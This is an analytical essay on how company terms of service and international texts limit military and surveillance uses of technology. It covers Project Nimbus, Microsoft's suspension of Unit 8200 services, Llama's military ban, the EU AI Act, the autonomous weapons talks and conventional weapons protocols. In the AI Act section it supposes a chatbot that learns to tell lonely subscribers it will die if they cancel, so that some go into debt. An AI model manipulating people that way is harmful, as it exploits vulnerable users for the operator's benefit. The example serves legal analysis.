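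The Israeli government's overview of the contract contradicts this, according to The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024). It states that "Adjusted Terms of Service are the only terms that shall apply". This goes further than a precedence clause, under which the supplier's terms still apply wherever they don't conflict with the customer's. The Finance Ministry says the adjusted terms are confidential, so they may repeat some of Google's usual bans. But the overview states that the government may "make any use of any service" in the catalogue. A second document, on third-party software sold through Nimbus, rules out restrictions of any kind, "including 'permitted use' rules".

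In October 2025, an investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and *The Guardian*, republished by The Wire, revealed more of the contract. According to leaked Finance Ministry documents, Google and Amazon may not suspend Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service or they change their policies. Suspending access would expose them to legal action and heavy financial penalties. A ministry analysis reportedly lists only three limits on use: the government must not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. This is close to an any-lawful-use clause, except that the customer's own state, rather than Google's home country, writes the relevant law.

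The power to rewrite the terms may also have passed from the company to the customer. Before the bid, a Google lawyer warned executives that the contract would be non-negotiable and that the Israeli government had a "unilateral right to impose contract changes".

Another reported provision applies when a foreign court makes one of the companies hand over Israel's data and forbids it to tell Israel. The company must then send the Israeli government a payment within 24 hours. The amount is based on the foreign country's telephone dialling code, with 1,000 shekels standing for the United States and 3,900 for Italy, so Israel learns of the order and its origin without the company mentioning either. Several legal experts thought this might comply with the letter of the law but not its spirit, while others, including former US prosecutors, said it could breach the companies' duty to keep a subpoena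 secret. Amazon said it had no processes for circumventing its confidentiality obligations, Google called any suggestion of illegality false, and the ministry denied compelling companies to break the law.

Israeli officials wanted the ban on suspension because they feared that courts, shareholders or employees would pressure the companies into cutting off a service. That is a reasonable concern for a government that moves its tax and hospital records onto foreign companies' servers. A guarantee for civilian services and a long notice period for everything else could have met much of the need, but the reported term protects intelligence databases as firmly as hospital records.

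In November 2026 *The Guardian* reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's servers in early 2024 to use its facial recognition service, Rekognition. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* adds that the military reportedly used the service to look for hostages as well as suspected militants. Amazon's cloud division responded that it had no "visibility" into what customers run. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* reports that the military department told Amazon what it intended to do, which, if true, weakens that response. But whatever Amazon knew, it could not have suspended the service without facing penalties under the reported Nimbus terms.

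### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft kept the right to suspend services to Israel's military and eventually used it. The case shows that a supplier may know little about a forbidden use on its own servers.

In May 2025, after protests by employees, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the Israel Ministry of Defense had broken the company's terms. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. On 6 August, *The Guardian* reported that the Israeli military was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. According to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy*, the recordings were held by Unit 8200, Israel's electronic spying agency, which reportedly handled millions of calls a day. Microsoft replied that its standard terms prohibited such use, and hired the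 law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

On 25 September, Microsoft's president told employees that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a ministry unit that he did not name. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, says the investigators never opened the customer's files and worked from Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages. They found evidence about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked *The Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

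Many of those business records presumably existed in May as well, but the company lacked a specific allegation to guide its search. It got one only because people with inside knowledge spoke to journalists.

Microsoft has a strong reason not to search its customers' files for violations. Hospitals, banks and newspapers store confidential material on Azure, and most would leave if Microsoft's staff could browse it. The company's terms allow more monitoring of its AI services, where automated classifiers can look for misuse, but these classifiers check requests to an AI system and do not examine an archive of stored recordings.

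The ban is also less explicit than Microsoft's statements suggest. The acceptable use policy on its website in August 2026 does not contain the words "mass surveillance". It forbids customers to use the services illegally or "to violate the rights of others", and Microsoft evidently reads the second phrase to cover mass surveillance of civilians. The separate code of conduct is more specific, but it applies only to AI services. It bans "unlawful" surveillance, which has little effect if the customer's own law permits the surveillance. It also bans "ongoing surveillance" and persistent tracking of an individual without valid consent, with no exception for lawful spying. Intelligence agencies don't ask for consent, so this second ban would rule out much of their work. An agency might still argue that a single search through old recordings is not "ongoing".

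These broad terms let Microsoft act within weeks without having to prove a breach of Israeli law. The ministry had a chance to show that its use was legitimate, but Microsoft made the decision. The same terms would have let Microsoft decide that nothing was wrong, as it had in May.

The suspension may not have ended the surveillance. Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the military from moving the work to another of its hundreds of Azure subscriptions, according to an Associated Press story carried by SecurityWeek. Intelligence sources told *The Guardian* that Unit 8200 planned to transfer the recordings to Amazon, whose Nimbus contract reportedly forbids the kind of suspension Microsoft had imposed. A company's terms apply only to its own services, so a customer can often avoid them by switching to another willing supplier.

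Microsoft closed the matter in June 2026 without changing its findings. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* points out that nobody had examined the contents of the military's data. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* includes among its follow-up steps better human rights reviews before signing national security contracts, periodic checks on how its policies apply as circumstances change, and a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. The reviews before signing look the most useful, because Microsoft can ask customers about their plans at that stage without opening any files.

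### Meta's Llama licence and copies that nobody can recall

Microsoft could switch off a service, but Meta lets people download its Llama models and run them on their own computers, so it has no account to suspend and no logs to inspect. The Llama licence has an acceptable use policy that forbids "military, warfare" and "espionage" uses, among others.

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some at institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early Llama model into a military tool called ChatBIT. Their paper described uses in gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Reuters did not establish that the army had put the tool into service. Meta said that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorized and broke its policy. The policy's wording plainly covered a military chatbot, but Meta had no practical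 way to make the researchers stop.

Developers would also find it difficult to enforce their terms in court. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright law probably doesn't protect a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If so, a developer may have nothing to license and would have to rely on contract law and other claims, which have their own problems. Contract law is particularly weak against someone who gets a copy of the model from a third party and never agrees to the licence. Henderson and Lemley found that developers had suspended some accounts for breaking their terms, but that none had sued for damages or an injunction.

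Days after the Reuters report, Meta announced an exception to the military ban that let US defence and national security agencies and their contractors use Llama. It made similar exceptions for some close allies. Meta argued that wide use of American open models would serve the security and economic interests of the United States and its allies. The ban therefore no longer applied to the armed forces most likely to respect it, and the Chinese researchers already had a copy of the model.

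### Anthropic's ownership rule

Companies also rewrite their terms to close loopholes. Anthropic had long refused to serve customers in certain countries, including China, but the restriction depended mainly on where a customer was, so a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in Singapore and open an account there.

In September 2025, Anthropic extended the ban to organizations, wherever they operate, that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. It said such subsidiaries could face legal pressure to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and might use Claude to build military applications or competing models. The words "directly or indirectly" prevent a parent company from avoiding the ban by owning a subsidiary through a chain of holding companies. The US government has considered similar ownership rules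 for its export controls on chips.

A Chinese parent might still cut its stake to 49 per cent and keep control through voting rights or a loan agreement. Anthropic partly anticipated this in its announcement, which covers organizations whose ownership subjects them to control from a barred region and gives majority ownership as one example. That standard could apply to the 49 per cent subsidiary if Anthropic finds out who controls it. A customer that lies about its ownership, or buys access through a reseller, breaks the terms but may keep the account until Anthropic notices.

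Anthropic made this change without negotiating with any of the customers it excluded. Closing the same gap in a treaty would have required the agreement of its parties, possibly including the one exploiting it. The best argument for letting companies revise their own terms is that new forms of misuse appear faster than anyone can renegotiate thousands of contracts. A company could keep most of that flexibility while making it harder to drop a limit quietly, for example by publishing every old version and giving notice before it removes a ban.

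## International texts on AI: the Council of Europe convention, the EU's prohibited practices and the autonomous weapons talks

Governments that want a common rule on AI have to agree on its wording, whereas an AI company can rewrite its terms of service by itself. Governments that dislike a limit usually ask for an exception before they accept it. The Council of Europe's convention on AI lets governments exempt national security work and choose how far to regulate companies. The EU's AI Act has stronger bans, though whether one of them applies depends largely on how long the police wait before searching their footage. Talks on autonomous weapons have produced a definition but no treaty.

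### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 states, separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention is the first binding international treaty on AI, and it requires governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 sets out what the treaty covers.

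Governments must apply the Council of Europe convention to public authorities and to private actors "acting on their behalf". For other private actors, they need only "address risks and impacts" in a manner "conforming with the object and purpose" of the convention. Each government declares whether it will do this by applying the convention's principles and obligations to those actors or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration at any time.

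The convention covers a firm's work when a police force hires it to match faces from street cameras. If a supermarket chain buys the same software to recognize people it has banned, a government that has chosen "other appropriate measures" might publish advice for retailers and consider its duty done. Another party could object that advice alone doesn't serve the convention's purpose, but the text sets no minimum. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warns that this lack of clarity is especially serious because private companies develop and deploy so much AI.

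According to press reports from January 2024, the United States, an observer at the Council of Europe, led the attempt to leave companies out of the treaty by default. The European Commission opposed this. The declaration system was a compromise that let the EU apply the treaty to companies without requiring the United States to do so.

A party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", and "related to" is very broad. An interior ministry that scored people at marches for their risk of extremism would probably say this was related to national security, and the convention has no court to review that claim. According to Opinio Juris, the official explanatory report applies the exemption no matter what type of entity does the work, so it can cover a contractor.

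The exemption applies "with the understanding that" such activities respect international law and democratic institutions. This adds little protection because human rights law already binds these governments, but it stops them from arguing that the exemption overrides that law. Someone on the ministry's list could still complain to the European Court of Human Rights under the older European Convention on Human Rights.

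Article 3 also excludes national defence entirely. The European Commission (2025) traces this exclusion to the Council of Europe's own statute, so no government had to win it in these talks. It is less clear who asked for the national security exemption. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes such exemptions as the usual ones needed to satisfy multiple nations, which is plausible but doesn't identify the nations.

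The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three by Council of Europe members, as Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, but the EU is not a member of the organization, so its ratification can't count towards the three. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch treaty record, includes signatures up to June 2026 but gives no date on which the convention takes effect for the EU, so it had apparently not entered into force by then. Canada, Israel and Japan had signed but not ratified.

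### The AI Act's exclusion for national security

EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* records that the EU implements the convention through its own legislation. The main law is the AI Act of 2024, which binds companies directly. A company that engages in a prohibited practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever uses them. The word "exclusively" makes this exemption narrower than the convention's. Suppose an intelligence service buys a system that tracks faces across a city's cameras. The act doesn't apply while the service uses the system only to look for foreign spies, but if it lets the city police use the system to look for burglars, the act applies to the police.

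Under the same article, the act does not affect member states' powers over national security. A government will usually be the first to decide what counts as national security, though a court may later disagree. In a 2020 case about phone data, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But someone would have to know the spy-hunting system existed before they could ask a court whether the police were also using it.

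### The same footage, live and the next day

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists prohibited practices, and its first bans took effect on 2 February 2025. One of them forbids the use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. This mostly affects police who match faces from street cameras against a watchlist as people walk past.

Under the act, identification is "real-time" if capturing the face, comparing it and identifying the person all happen "without a significant delay". The definition also includes "limited short delays in order to avoid circumvention", so the police can't escape the ban by holding each image for thirty seconds. In guidelines published in February 2025, which don't bind the courts, the European Commission suggests that a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded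 them.

Suppose a camera outside a railway station films 5,000 people at a demonstration. A man breaks a shop window, and the shopkeeper photographs him. The police want to match the photograph against the live video while the crowd is still there. The EU's AI Act forbids this because breaking a window is not serious enough for any of the exceptions.

On Saturday the police run the same photograph through the same software, this time on the recording. The act treats this search as high-risk but does not prohibit it. The search must be linked to a specific offence, in this case the broken window. The police normally need authorization from a judge or an independent authority within 48 hours, but not for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. The software still has to check every face in the crowd to find one man. Under the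 Commission's test, the police might not have to wait until Saturday, since most of the crowd will have left the station by Friday evening.

The act does bar the police from using the delayed search in an untargeted way, with no link to a crime, the threat of a crime or a missing person, so they can't search the footage simply to list everyone who attended. This limit is among the rules for high-risk systems. The act originally scheduled those rules for August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

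One good reason to treat live searches more strictly than delayed ones is that officers may arrest a wrongly identified person within minutes, before anyone has checked the match. The act's preamble makes this point, and adds that live identification can make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from assembling. That second concern also applies to delayed searches, because a demonstrator who expects the police to identify her the next day may well stay at home.

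The ban on live searches has three exceptions. The police may look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use live searches to counter an imminent threat to life or a "genuine and foreseeable" threat of a terrorist attack. They may also look for suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

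These exceptions have stronger safeguards than most exceptions in the Pentagon's contracts. They apply only in countries that have passed a law allowing them. Each use must be "strictly necessary", with limits on time, place and the people sought, and a judge or independent authority must approve it in advance. In an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours, but if refused they must stop and delete the results. A government worried about an attack on a Christmas market could still get live matching there for weeks if it persuaded a judge or independent authority to approve it.

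The ban also covers only "use", whereas most others in Article 5 cover selling too. A company can therefore supply a live system to a police force, which can leave it installed for the permitted cases. The equipment would then be in place if a later government wanted to widen the exceptions.

### Emotion recognition and manipulation

Article 5 also forbids AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except where its use is "intended" for medical or safety reasons. Because the exception depends on intent, employers can choose a reason that fits it. A construction company could install cameras that detect stress among its crane operators, citing safety, and then use them to identify which operators seem unhappy around their manager.

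The Commission's guidelines narrow the exception for medical and safety uses. Under them, "safety" covers protecting life and health but not property, and general monitoring of stress or burnout doesn't qualify as a medical use. Tiredness and pain fall outside the ban because they aren't emotions under the act, so a haulage company can use a camera system that alerts drowsy drivers.

Another gap arises because the EU's ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but the ban doesn't stop it from tracking its customers' anger. A manager could still learn a good deal about employees by seeing which of them had the angriest callers.

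The drafters chose more protective words for manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) bans certain manipulative techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to reduce cancellations, and the chatbot learns to tell lonely subscribers that it will die if they leave. Some go into debt to keep paying. If the ban covered only intentional distortion, the company could argue that it only wanted fewer cancellations. The words "or the effect" rule out that defence, and the preamble confirms that the company need not have intended the harm.

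A lawyer for the company could still argue that the ban doesn't apply. It requires techniques that are subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive", and "purposefully" could make the company's intentions relevant again. The company could also dispute whether the distortion was material or the harm significant. But these arguments are harder to make than the Pentagon's possible argument under OpenAI's contract that it hadn't meant to watch the 3,000 Americans on its map.

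### How the weapons talks define an autonomous weapon

Because the convention and the AI Act both exclude defence, governments have discussed autonomous weapons elsewhere. Most of the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on particular weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a text. In 2023 they asked a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The parties had not agreed that the result would be binding.

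The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. Its wording differs in several places from the December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). "LAWS" stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems, and "IHL" for international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" | A combination "operating together" that is "capable of" this "in a way that results in loss of life" |
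| The human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| The law to follow | "International law, in particular IHL" | IHL only |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | No reference |
| Making or transferring weapons that can't comply with IHL | States "shall refrain" from it | Paragraph deleted |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | No reference |

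The definition is one of the better-drafted parts of the report. In a meeting transcript published by the United Nations, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said on the record that it depends on what a system can do. The group had considered wording based on a system's design purpose or primary function, but did not adopt it. A manufacturer might sell a reconnaissance drone with a software mode that lets it find and attack vehicles by itself. Under the rejected wording, the manufacturer could argue that the drone fell outside the definition because its primary function was taking pictures. Under the agreed wording, the attack mode is enough to bring the drone within the definition.

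This breadth causes its own problems. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a network of sensors, software and weapons, the parts that find and strike a target may change from one attack to the next. Equipment that isn't a weapon might count as part of one just because it could contribute to an attack, and might then need a legal review. It is unclear whether the negotiators intended this.

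The definition also covers only systems that work "without intervention by a human being operating the system". SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted that an earlier draft would not cover AI that recommends targets to people, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. The final wording seems to leave the same gap, since Israel's Lavender system falls outside the definition if an operator's hurried approval of each target counts as intervention.

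The chair also distinguished a class of targets from a specific group chosen by military personnel. The definition applies if an officer orders drones to attack any truck of a certain type in a valley, because the drones select the trucks. It apparently does not apply if the officer picks out one particular convoy. The distinction is sensible because a person has chosen the convoy, but someone will have to decide how large and how loosely described a "specific group" can be.

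### Human control in the final report

Moving the word "human" may have weakened the requirement of control. The word naturally describes both nouns in "human judgement and control", but only the second in "control and human judgment", so a government could argue that software may do the controlling. That argument might well fail, as Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) takes the report to require human control, and France has said the same. But Italy described the human role as exercised "directly or indirectly", according to a transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Indirect control might include an officer's approval of the drones' software a year earlier.

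Some governments also recorded their own interpretations. Türkiye said that the words on control and judgment set no new standard beyond existing humanitarian law and don't require constant, direct human control. It also said that "must" reflects only states' existing obligations wherever it appears. Russia accepts that human control is important, but wants each state to decide its "specific forms and methods". A limit that left those decisions to each state would resemble the Pentagon's reported offer to Anthropic, under which the Pentagon would restrict some uses as it deemed appropriate.

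Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. *The Washington Post* reported in September that the two countries' diplomats had heavily edited the text on the last day, in a closed meeting with the UN cameras off. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026) summarizes that report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The deletions included requirements that systems work predictably and reliably and that people review AI-selected targets before an attack. Russia and the United States each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

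The United States described its concerns as technical. Its delegate said the text should state existing law accurately and make clear where it went further, because the participating countries are parties to different treaties. That is a fair reason to reword a sentence that presents "predictability" as an established legal duty, but a weaker one for deleting human review of targets, which the report could have recommended without calling it law. According to Tan, the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09 contained provisions similar to some of the deleted ones.

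Earlier that week, In den Bosch removed the paragraph banning the making or transfer of weapons that can't be used lawfully, because of a dispute over one verb. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked watering down duties that states already had. He left the subject for future negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil said they regretted this. Google's Pentagon agreement shows why he was wary of "should", but avoiding it here left the report with nothing on the subject.

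### The November 2026 Review Conference

The experts' report went to a Review Conference in Geneva in November, where the parties had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Most wanted to. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporting or open to a binding instrument. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient.

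Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the mandate's wording changed through the final night. He supports a treaty and openly criticises both countries. The conference began the week with a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday "protocol" had become "framework protocol", a term nobody in the room seemed able to explain, and later "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

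The experts have until the end of 2028 to draw up "an instrument". The parties will then decide whether it should be binding, and any of them can block that decision. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward" and said the consensus rule had prevented an immediate treaty mandate. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome. In a working paper for the September talks, the ICRC (2026) had asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. The term "an instrument" leaves open whether the text will include such a ban.

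Negotiators who accept weaker wording argue that a strict treaty without the main military powers would mostly bind countries that don't build these weapons. Portugal's delegate told the experts that the optimal was an enemy of the good. India values the CCW because it brings the major military powers together with a wider membership, and South Korea warned that rules made without them would be less effective. The December draft said that crews should be able to deactivate an autonomous weapon in time. If Russia and the United States observed that modest precaution, it might save more lives than a complete ban observed only by Austria and Panama.

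This argument is good only if the narrower text changes what the powerful countries do, and so far there is little sign of that. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report created no new obligations, and Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. If the final instrument only restates the laws of war, persuading those countries to join will achieve very little.

The agreed definition could still be useful in a treaty negotiated outside the CCW, where Russia and the United States would have no veto. Løvold thinks governments serious about the problem will now have to negotiate elsewhere. South Africa, which wants a clear mandate to negotiate, had warned against doing so in September because it feared competing talks would deepen the divisions.

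## Bans on incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and cluster munitions

The CCW, the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, has protocols on incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Both define a weapon by what it was designed to do. The separate *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) defines cluster munitions by both their design and a list of technical features. Armies have fought wars under all three texts, so there is some evidence of how well each kind of definition works.

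### "Primarily designed" to burn

Protocol III of 1980 defines an incendiary weapon as one "primarily designed to set fire to objects or to cause burn injury". Napalm bombs and flamethrowers qualify. The protocol excludes munitions with "incidental incendiary effects", such as illuminants, tracers, smoke and signalling systems.

White phosphorus catches fire when it meets oxygen. According to Human Rights Watch's *Uncontrolled Burn* (2026), it burns at around 815°C and makes dense white smoke for about seven minutes. Armies use the smoke to hide troops, but they also use white phosphorus to ignite fuel and ammunition and to drive people out of bunkers. When a shell bursts in the air, it scatters burning felt wedges across an area 125 to 250 metres wide. Makers generally design these shells to produce smoke or light, so they fall outside the protocol.

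White phosphorus causes much the same burns as an incendiary weapon. In 2009 an eight-year-old Afghan girl, Razia, arrived at a US military hospital with white phosphorus still in her face and throat. When staff gave her oxygen, the remnants reignited and melted the mask.

The drafters knew about such injuries. At a conference in Lucerne in 1974, burn specialists had testified that napalm and white phosphorus caused deeper and more painful burns than other sources of heat. Some governments objected to leaving white phosphorus out, but those that wanted a complete ban on incendiary weapons settled for a weaker text during the Cold War.

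The protocol also has a weaker rule for ground-launched weapons. It forbids attacks with air-delivered incendiary weapons on any military target within a concentration of civilians, but an army may attack such a target with incendiary artillery if the target is "clearly separated" from the civilians and the army takes "all feasible precautions" to limit the fire. Human Rights Watch (2024) suggests that this difference reflects worries during the negotiations, when many people associated incendiary weapons with American aircraft dropping napalm on Vietnam. Even if governments extended the definition to white phosphorus, an artillery commander could still argue that his target was far enough from the nearest houses.

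### White phosphorus in Iraq, Gaza and Lebanon

US forces fired white phosphorus in the Iraqi city of Fallujah in November 2004. Officials first said the troops had used it only to illuminate enemy positions. A year later the Pentagon acknowledged that troops had also fired it at insurgents, to force them into the open, where high explosives could kill them. It maintained that white phosphorus was a conventional munition and lawful to use against enemy fighters.

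The United States had not yet joined Protocol III, but joining might have made little difference. The protocol's definition, read literally, depends on what a shell is designed to do, so a smoke shell does not count as an incendiary weapon even when a gunner fires it to burn people. The protocol also allows armies to use true incendiary weapons against fighters who are away from civilians. Britain, which was a party, also used white phosphorus in Iraq, according to Human Rights Watch's *Memo to CCW Delegates*. British ministers said their troops had used it only for smoke.

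Israel at first denied using white phosphorus in Gaza during the 2008–09 war, but later argued that its shells were smoke munitions, not incendiary weapons. Israel has never joined Protocol III, but it relied on the same distinction as its parties. In January 2009 Israeli shells burst over the headquarters of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, and the fires destroyed medical supplies worth $3.7 million. Israel said the smoke was meant to protect its forces from Hamas anti-tank crews nearby. A UN fact-finding mission called the use of white phosphorus in civilian areas "reckless", but accepted that international law did not ban the substance.

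Smoke can also save civilians. In 2017 a general in the US-led coalition against Islamic State said the coalition had used white phosphorus smoke in Mosul to screen people fleeing the city.

In 2013 the Israeli military said it was phasing out the white phosphorus smoke shells it had used in Gaza. But Ahmad Baydoun, a researcher at TU Delft, has recorded 286 bursts of white phosphorus over southern Lebanon between October 2023 and May 2026. Human Rights Watch confirmed that at least two shells burst over homes in the town of Yohmor on 3 March 2026. In 2023 the Israeli military said that such shells were lawful, that it fired them to make smoke and not to start fires, and that its procedures restricted their use in densely populated areas. The military also has a smoke shell without white phosphorus, the M150, which it has used before to hide troop movements, according to Kurdistan24's *HRW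 Says Israel Used White Phosphorus Over Residential Area in Southern Lebanon*.

Shells outside Protocol III are still subject to the general laws of war, which forbid attacks that can't distinguish civilians from fighters. Human Rights Watch argues that bursting white phosphorus over any populated area breaks this rule. Brian Cox, a retired US Army officer who teaches at Cornell Law School, disagrees. HonestReporting, a media watchdog that defends Israel, quotes his complaint that journalists wrongly treat white phosphorus as an incendiary weapon under Protocol III. Cox is right about the protocol, but Human Rights Watch accepts that point and bases its argument on the general rule. The exclusion therefore matters mainly because it leaves these shells under a standard that each army applies to its own attacks, instead of a fairly specific rule about fire and civilians.

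Panama has proposed a definition that would "focus on the effects that these weapons have on people, regardless of their purpose". The drafters had good reason not to go that far, since tracer bullets and ordinary explosive shells also start fires. A narrower amendment could cover munitions that scatter burning material but not those that start fires only incidentally.

Russia has repeatedly used the CCW's consensus rule to block even a dedicated discussion of Protocol III. Article 36's *Challenging incendiary weapons* says Cuba has done so too. At the November 2026 Review Conference, several countries again asked for talks, but a few others blocked the proposal, according to Anadolu Agency's *Israel's use of white phosphorus in Gaza, Lebanon violates international law*.

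The United States joined Protocol III in 2009 with a reservation claiming the right to use incendiary weapons against a military target among civilians if it judges that they would cause fewer casualties or less damage than the alternatives. Burning a store of biological weapons, for example, might be safer than blowing it up. Human Rights Watch (2010) argues that the reservation undermines the existing rules, and the reservation does let the army that wants to attack judge which weapon would do less harm.

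### Blinding lasers

Protocol IV, which CCW members adopted in October 1995, forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision". The ban also depends on what weapons are designed to do, but it covers them even if blinding people is only "one of their combat functions". A manufacturer therefore can't avoid it by combining a blinding weapon with a rangefinder. Similar wording in Protocol III would make it much harder to exclude a shell that its maker sells both for making smoke and for setting fire to fuel dumps.

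The other terms are narrower. "Unenhanced vision" means the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses, so the ban does not cover a laser designed to blind a gunner only when he looks through a telescopic sight. "Permanent blindness" means an irreversible loss of sight that leaves vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes open. Someone with 20/200 vision can read a letter from 20 feet that most people can read from 200. A soldier who permanently loses the sight of one eye but still sees well with the other is not blind under this definition.

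Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, shoot down drones and destroy cameras or missile sensors. They may also use dazzlers, which are designed to overwhelm a person's sight temporarily, though a powerful one can injure the eye at close range. Accidental blinding during legitimate use of a laser doesn't break the ban, though the Federation of American Scientists notes that armies must take all feasible precautions against it.

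These limits probably made the ban possible. In January 1995 an American delegate, Michael Matheson, said that a ban's harm to legitimate military lasers would outweigh any humanitarian benefit. Nine months later the conference adopted a text that did not restrict most of those lasers, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*.

Supporters count Protocol IV as a success because governments banned a weapon before armies had used it widely. The reference article *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* quotes the view that they acted before "a stream of victims" had shown its effects. That view may overstate how early they acted, since the CIA attributed more than 4,000 eye injuries among Iranian soldiers in the 1980s to Iraqi lasers. Still, the Chinese arms company Norinco, which advertised a portable laser for injuring eyes in 1995, reportedly stopped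 making it in 2000.

Physics Today's *Laser blinding weapons in Iraq* (2006) notes that the treaty has no system for checking compliance. The ban has apparently held anyway, perhaps because armies had little need to blind people permanently when they could dazzle them temporarily or shoot them. Armies had much more use for white phosphorus smoke, so the success of Protocol IV doesn't prove that its wording would have worked for Protocol III.

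### The five criteria for cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, or submunitions, over a wide area. Those that fail to explode can kill people years later. The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of these weapons. It had 112 parties in late 2025, according to Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025).

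The treaty defines a cluster munition as one "designed to disperse or release explosive submunitions each weighing less than 20 kilograms". It excludes munitions designed to dispense smoke, so this ban does not cover a white phosphorus shell that scatters burning wedges over a village either. Article 2(2)(c) also excludes a munition, but only if it has all five of the features below.

The French-Swedish BONUS artillery shell shows how the test works. It releases two warheads that search for armoured vehicles as they fall. Its French manufacturer, KNDS (2024), gives the warheads' number and weight.

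| Required feature | BONUS |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | Two |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | 6.5 kg each |
| Each is designed to "detect and engage a single target object" | Each looks for one vehicle and fires at it |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Yes |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Yes; the fuze stops working when its battery runs out |

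The convention therefore permits BONUS, and France and Sweden, which are both parties, keep it in service. ARES's *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (2021) assesses similar weapons, including the German SMArt 155, which also carries two submunitions. General Dynamics says the SMArt 155 has two redundant self-destruction mechanisms.

The American XM1208 shell shows why the treaty has to require all the features together. It carries nine submunitions, which is below the limit of ten, but they are light anti-personnel bomblets that spray fragments over an area, so they do not meet the requirements on weight and on engaging a single target. A 155-millimetre shell could hardly meet the weight requirement with nine submunitions, because together they would have to weigh more than 36 kilograms, and a complete BONUS shell weighs only about 45.

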